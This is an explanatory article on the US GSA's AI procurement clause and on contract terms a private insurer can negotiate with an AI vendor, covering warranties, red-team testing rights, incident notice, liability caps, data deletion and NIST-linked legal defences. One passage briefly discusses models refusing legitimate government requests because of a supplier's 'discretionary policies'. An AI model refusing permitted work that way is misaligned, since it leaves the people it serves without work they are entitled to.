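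Each objection is reasonable by itself, but if GSA had accepted both in full, only the government would have been responsible for the model. Palantir can't retrain another company's model, but it chooses which models to offer and what those models can access, and it could fairly be held responsible for those decisions. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, argued along similar lines to Palantir in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It said that contractors can be responsible only for what they control, and that they generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its provider's staff from reviewing content.

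GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position. The June draft had tied duties to four roles, such as developer and system operator, but the final text ties them to handling government data instead. Contractors also don't have to pass down the foreign-control rules for fully open models, whose code and training data are public along with their weights. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, for which only the weights are public. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) had called the June draft's duties for open-weight developers unworkable. A company that only publishes weights does not seem to be a "subcontractor" under the final definition, so it's unclear how the foreign-control rules would apply to it. A contractor building on such a model should ask the contracting officer about this before signing.

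Palantir got much less of what it asked for. It had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency has no independent authority to make government-wide rules and that the terms are incompatible with commercial practice. GSA went ahead with the rule, and the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause.

Suppliers also won some changes on ownership. According to Alston & Bird, public commenters had asked GSA to exclude logs and similar system-generated data from the outputs that the government owns. The final definition excludes technical system-level information and the contractor's own underlying material. GSA also adopted a test close to one proposed by Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University, which protects records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how it works.

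The rules on neutrality remain contentious. GSA cut its list of "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on building "partisan or ideological judgments" into models. "Hallelujah," Tillipman said in Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. But the government can still ask for documents about those principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was better balanced, but warned that officials could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor.

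Vague test criteria are a more serious problem when the customer can suspend the product. If an agency may suspend a product after a test whose criteria the supplier has never seen, the supplier can't prepare for the test and may not be able to tell whether the problem is security or politics. A private buyer has the same reason to put its tests in a contract annex, or at least to describe them there and keep only the exact attacks secret.

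### What private buyers can get

A private buyer can copy much of GSA's clause, but it lacks the government's purchasing power, and its vendor may be bound by a large developer's standard terms. In *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) judged that these terms almost certainly conflicted with parts of the June draft, including the ban on training models with government data.

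OpenAI and Anthropic have for some years promised business customers, though not all consumers, not to train on their content by default. They have also offered to defend business customers against some copyright claims. They have been much less willing to guarantee that answers are correct, and have generally capped their liability at about a year's fees. Developers revise these terms often, so a buyer should read the current version and attach a dated copy to the contract.

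Restrictions on who may read the data are harder to agree on, because developers often reserve the right to have staff review content that an automatic system has flagged as possible abuse. An insurer could ask for an exemption, which large customers sometimes get, or use the tool only for documents it is willing to let those staff read.

#### Warranties

A vendor should be willing to warrant facts it knows, such as that its questionnaire answers are accurate, that it ran the tests in the annex and that the product uses a named model version. No sensible vendor will warrant that a language model is secure. The customer should attach the questionnaire answers to the contract and require the vendor to correct any that stop being true.

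#### Audits and tests

A large developer is unlikely to let every customer's auditors into its offices, and many separate inspections would create a security risk. An outside audit report is a fair substitute for most purposes. The right to test the product is easier to grant and usually more useful to the buyer. It should be in writing, because developers' terms often forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what a red team tries to do. If the vendor can't give permission on the developer's behalf, it should get the developer's permission before the tests start.

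#### Notice of incidents

Vendors often prefer a notice deadline that runs from the day they "confirm" an incident, so a slow investigation can delay the notice for weeks. The insurer should ask for notice within 72 hours of the first reasonable suspicion, and accept that some early warnings will be false. Flaws that nobody has yet exploited need different terms, because telling hundreds of customers about an unfixed flaw may help attackers. The vendor could promise to report serious flaws once it has fixed them, or after 90 days if it has not.

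#### Subcontractors

The March draft of the GSA clause required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before adding or materially changing a service provider. An insurer could ask its vendor for the same notice and for the right to end the contract without penalty if it objects to the change. The vendor probably can't impose the insurer's terms on the model's developer, but it can forward the developer's notices within a few days, stay on one model version where the developer allows it, and keep a second model ready.

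A contract term that the vendor cannot meet gives the insurer little protection. The June draft barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but stated that this did not require retraining. A contractor may be unable to make another company's model comply, as Ramsden and Loring objected. A term about something the vendor controls, such as how quickly it reports repeated refusals, would protect the insurer better.

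#### Liability caps

If the insurer pays $60,000 a year for the tool and a leak of confidential contracts costs it $3 million, a liability cap of one year's fees would limit its recovery to 2% of the loss. Buyers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but even five years' fees would cover only 10%, and a vendor with 20 employees might go bankrupt before paying much more. Requiring the vendor to carry cyber insurance helps if the policy doesn't exclude AI. To limit the losses that remain uncovered, the insurer has to keep its most sensitive contracts out of the tool.

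#### Exit

When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires permanent deletion of government data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text so that software can search it by meaning.) This wording is worth copying because a vendor that deletes only the uploaded files may keep a model trained on them. Zava suggests asking for the format of the deletion record before signing and checking that it covers each item. Before the data is deleted, the insurer should export it in a usable form, including the notes and corrections its staff added.

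Buyers without a specialist lawyer can use published contract wording. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, cover risk management, data, documentation, cybersecurity and audits. They leave liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so a buyer can't use them without one.

### What naming NIST is worth in law

Naming a NIST document can have legal value even when it makes a poor contractual promise, because some American states give a defence to companies that follow one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review,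 if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Another is red-team testing, so a vendor that carries out the insurer's retests may gain some legal protection of its own.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 originally offered a similar defence to companies that followed the AI Risk Management Framework. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026 while lawmakers kept debating changes, so a company should check the current text before relying on the defence.

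Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a defence to certain lawsuits after a data breach if they had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53.

None of these laws gives special status to the SSDF or its AI profile, so a vendor that follows only SP 800-218A can't assume it has a defence. The vendor could still cite the profile as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence suit, and a customer could cite it to show what a careful developer would have done. The Texas defence applies to actions brought by the attorney general, and Ohio's applies to tort claims, which are claims for wrongful harm that don't depend on a contract. Neither would stop the insurer from suing its vendor for breaking the retesting clause.

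The Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's document, but a contract is easier to enforce if it names a specific version. The insurer can name the version that applies at signing and give the parties 90 days after each new edition to agree on changes. Until they agree, the old list stays in force, so the vendor knows which tests it must run.
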